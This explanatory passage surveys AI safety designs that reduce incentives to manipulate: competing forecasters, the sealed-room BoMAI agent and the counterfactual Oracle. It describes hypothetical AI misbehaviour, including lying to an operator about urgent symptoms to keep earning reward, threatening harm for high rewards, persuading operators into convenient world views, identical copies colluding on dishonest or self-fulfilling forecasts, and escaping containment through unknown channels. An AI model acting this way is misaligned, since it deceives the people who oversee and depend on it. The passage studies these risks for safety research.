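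Hudson proves that, under this arrangement, the town hires the best contractor in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own forecasts. All the forecasts for that contractor are also honest. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike can achieve this unless it is zero-sum.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. The training rewarded them for influencing which action a simulated user chose. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, overall accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that networks had already learned. Hudson built in the reward for steering,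 so the experiment shows that competition can counteract such a reward but does not show that ordinary training creates one.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that knew more about contractor B than its rival did could gain an advantage by getting the town to hire B. In one version of the experiment, the two forecasts came from randomly altered versions of the same network, so they could disagree, and competition still worked. Hudson leaves a proof for forecasters with different information to future work.

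The method also assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. Two forecasters that both wanted the footbridge to be late could agree to lie about A without hurting their scores. Identical copies always score zero against each other, whatever they say. If each copy expects the other to do whatever it does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the competition gives neither a reason to be honest.

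## Designs that remove the incentive and leave the channel open

Competing forecasters still earn rewards that depend on what happens after people read their forecasts. Two other designs remove that dependence. Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) collects its whole reward before its answer can affect anything outside the room. The counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. People still read and act on BoMAI's answers and the Oracle's unrewarded ones, so the channel to the outside stays open.

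### A sealed room and an early reward

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI as a program on a computer sealed in a room with its operator. The program prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the program gets a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange. The program tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

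Suppose the operator asks whether a design for a footbridge will hold forty tonnes. The program answers "yes" with a page of calculations. The operator gives it a reward of 0.9 and leaves, and the town builds the bridge. The answer can affect rewards by two routes:

answer → operator → reward in this episode

answer → operator → outside world → operator's return → reward in a later episode

The causal path through the outside world leads only to rewards that the program doesn't count, so the program has no instrumental control incentive on the bridge or anything else outside, by the graphical criterion for incentives. But it does have one on the operator's opinion of the answer.

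### What the program has to believe

The causal graph describes the real room, but the program acts on a model it has to learn. Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. One model predicts the reward that the operator enters. Another predicts whatever the cell finally contains, including any change somebody makes after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the program's experience equally well. A program that adopted the second model would have a reason to influence what the operator did outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) warn in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

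Their solution is to give the two models different starting weights. Like a user of the universal prior, BoMAI considers every computable model of the world, but each model must work in two phases. During an episode, it predicts what the program will observe and earn, using a memory of only ℓ cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't make predictions. Its starting weight includes the factor

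β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

If β is one half, a model that needs 20 extra cells during an episode starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise equal model that doesn't.

Nothing outside can affect the sealed room during an episode, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then update it when memory is unlimited. But the model that predicts the final contents of the cell can't predict the reward without computing what the operator will do after leaving, so it must do that calculation during the episode, within the limited memory.

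### The theorem and its main assumption

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans with it. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the program's actions in that episode cause. They assume that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. They then prove that

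P(from some episode onwards, the program always uses a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof combines three facts. With enough experience, the most probable model becomes and stays accurate. If β is small enough, this model will very probably end up using no more memory than the true one. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one is benign.

The program also has to be useful, so a human mentor takes over some episodes to show it what to do, most often when the program estimates that it would learn a lot. Cohen and colleagues prove that the program eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that it consults the mentor less and less.

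The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of programs that perform simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum with three state variables, and 400 units for a two-legged walker with 24. But it had 1,600 units for a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, so network size doesn't depend only on the size of the environment. The comparison also doesn't test whether modelling a room together with its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest a test of that kind as the next step.

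### Why the guarantee holds only in the limit

The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before the program settles on a benign model. Until then, the program might plan with a model that gives it a reason to steer the outside world. For any fixed β, the theorem also leaves some probability that the program never settles on a benign model. Nobody could run the program as specified, because it has to consider every computable model.

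For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the program to learn early on that opening the door stops its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. The mentor could also teach it this deliberately.

The original version of the design penalised slow models instead of models that needed a lot of memory. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), the forum post that introduced the design, Christiano pointed out that a model could avoid most of the penalty by looking up predictions calculated in advance. The penalty would then have no effect until long after the program had become extremely intelligent. This didn't contradict the theorem, which concerned only what happens eventually, so a result of this kind can hold even when the design has a serious problem. Cohen accepted the point and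 later replaced the penalty.

Christiano also doubted that the theorem needed such a penalty. Whenever the program acts on a false belief about its reward, the result counts against that belief, so the program can make the mistake only a limited number of times. That proves it eventually stops, but one mistake might do permanent damage. Cohen replied that the proof doesn't rely on the program trying anything dangerous, because the penalty rules out the bad models without a test. Christiano wasn't convinced that this covered every kind of bad model.

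### Unknown channels

The argument depends on nothing getting out before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. A metal cage blocks electromagnetic signals, and artificial noise drowns out vibrations in the supports. They argue that this would cap the information the operator could send out at a chosen number of bits, and that a nation or a large company could afford it.

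They assume that information can travel only by light, moving matter, vibrations in matter or gravitational waves. This list includes only the channels people know about, and Lampson doubted that anyone could find every channel even in an ordinary computer system. Cohen considers an unknown physical channel very unlikely and would shut the system down or change the room if somebody discovered one, but that wouldn't help if the program discovered it first.

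A leak lets the program influence the outside world, but it gives the program an incentive to do so only if the effects can come back and change the reward before the episode ends. Designers therefore have to check for channels into the room as carefully as for channels out of it.

### Answers that please the operator

BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator in the room. In the comments on the forum post, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", giving it would make the operator leave and end the program's rewards, so the program would say "no". Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can judge and reward without leaving. The footbridge question fits poorly, because the operator has to reward the calculations before anyone can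 see whether the bridge stands.

Cohen and colleagues admit that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They think people can fix this fault by trial and error. If a convincing proposal proves wrong, the operators will know more when they judge the next one. They can also use another episode to ask for the best arguments against a proposal.

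The program might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

Dai's more serious worry was that the program might talk the operator into a world view that justified very generous rewards, and that the operator might then spread it to other people. The program would gain nothing from the spread, but a bad and extremely persuasive idea could do lasting harm. Cohen replied that extreme side effects are unlikely when nothing selects for them, but agreed that nobody could rule them out. He compared the worry to the question of whether the first nuclear reactions would ignite the atmosphere, which people were right to ask.

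Cohen's reply works well for harms that would require many unlikely steps. It is weaker for persuasive ideas, because the program does select its arguments for their power to convince the operator, and arguments that convince one person will often convince others.

### The counterfactual Oracle

BoMAI gets its reward before the answer can have effects outside. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead prevent the rewarded answers from having any effects. If designers always switched an Oracle off without a reward before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also have no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore hide a small, randomly chosen share of the answers, and call each such event an erasure.

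| | Erasure | No erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the answer | Nobody | People, after the Oracle has shut down |
| What the Oracle earns | A score for accuracy, once the outcome is known | 0 |

An automatic system calculates the score with a proper scoring rule. Let F be the quantity that the Oracle has to forecast and o its answer. A scoring rule S(F, o) is proper if, when the answer can't affect F, the average score is highest at o = E(F), the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives such a rule:

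S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

If g(o) = o², for example, this equals F² − (F − o)². The Oracle can't change F², so it maximises its score by minimising the squared error. The average squared error is

variance of F + (E(F) − o)²,

which is smallest when o = E(F). For instance, if a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 has an average squared error of 4, while a forecast of 5 has an error of 5 and a forecast of 8 has an error of 8.

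Now let p be the probability of an erasure, E. The Oracle earns nothing without one, so its average reward is

p × E(S(F, o) given E).

Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer can't affect F in those cases. The scoring rule is proper, so the best answer is

o = E(F given E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability p multiplies the reward without changing which answer is best, so a perfect Oracle would give the same answer whether erasures happened half the time or once in a thousand questions. But it mustn't know in advance whether an erasure will happen. If it knew that people would read an answer, it would earn 0 whatever it said and would have no reason to be accurate.

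The automatic system must be able to check the answers and must be impossible to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit was

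0.7 × its profit without a forecast + 0.6 × the forecast.

A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the published forecast was 6. The table also shows the forecast that would have come true after publication.

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Best counterfactual forecast | Profit after people read it | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
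| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The network learned only from erasures. Its average squared error on hidden forecasts fell to zero during training, but its error on published forecasts did not. Once the network forecasts every hidden profit perfectly, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would make if no forecast were published. The average squared error on published forecasts is then about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often.

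The published forecasts affected profits throughout, although the network had no incentive to favor one profit over another. This experiment couldn't show whether a more capable Oracle would manipulate people if given the chance, because the network learned only from cases where its forecasts had no effect and so never had that chance.

### Why a second Oracle can undo the guarantee

An erasure leaves people without an answer, so they may ask another Oracle. Suppose the first Oracle's forecast for the company that would otherwise earn 6 stays hidden, and a second Oracle publishes a forecast of 6. The profit rises to 7.8, and the automatic system scores the first Oracle against that figure. If the first Oracle expects this, its best answer is 7.8. It will then also give 7.8 when people do read its answer, and the profit will be 8.88.

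The designers wanted the expected profit if nobody reads either Oracle's answer. But the first Oracle forecasts the profit if nobody reads its own answer, and people may still read the other one. Its reward therefore depends again on how people react to a published forecast.

The problem is worse if the two Oracles are copies that reason like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy could then choose its answer as if it were also choosing the other's. For this company, both could forecast 10.5, which would come true. In the earlier bank example, they could choose between self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90%.

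Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is that nobody should ask a second Oracle the same question after an erasure. If the question is about a share price in three months, people would have to go without a forecast until then. A company could impose this rule on its own staff, but it couldn't stop a competitor from asking a different Oracle.

### Harm without an incentive

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on either design in 2025 or 2026, but two papers from those years discuss counterfactual questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking an AI what would happen if someone immediately deleted its answer. It warns that if this scenario contradicts everything in the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. The counterfactual Oracle avoids this problem because erasures actually happen.

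Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody will read it and people then do. The difference hardly matters for a weather forecast, but it matters a great deal when the outcome depends on how people respond to the answer.

Suppose the authorities plan to impose social distancing that would keep an epidemic small. A counterfactual Oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, correctly forecasts a small outbreak. The authorities read the forecast and cancel distancing as unnecessary, and a large outbreak follows. The Oracle answered accurately and gained nothing from the outbreak, but its answer still caused it. BoMAI could cause the same harm by persuading an operator who advised the authorities. Both designs remove a reason to steer the outside world, but neither prevents accidental harm, because people still act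 on the answers.

Preventing such harm requires a separate check on what each answer would do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the answer would be harmful. Bengio and colleagues would withhold a forecast if releasing it raised the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of giving no answer. Their safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors that affect one another. Such a check might stop the epidemic forecast, but it would have to predict how the authorities would react, which the counterfactual question leaves out.
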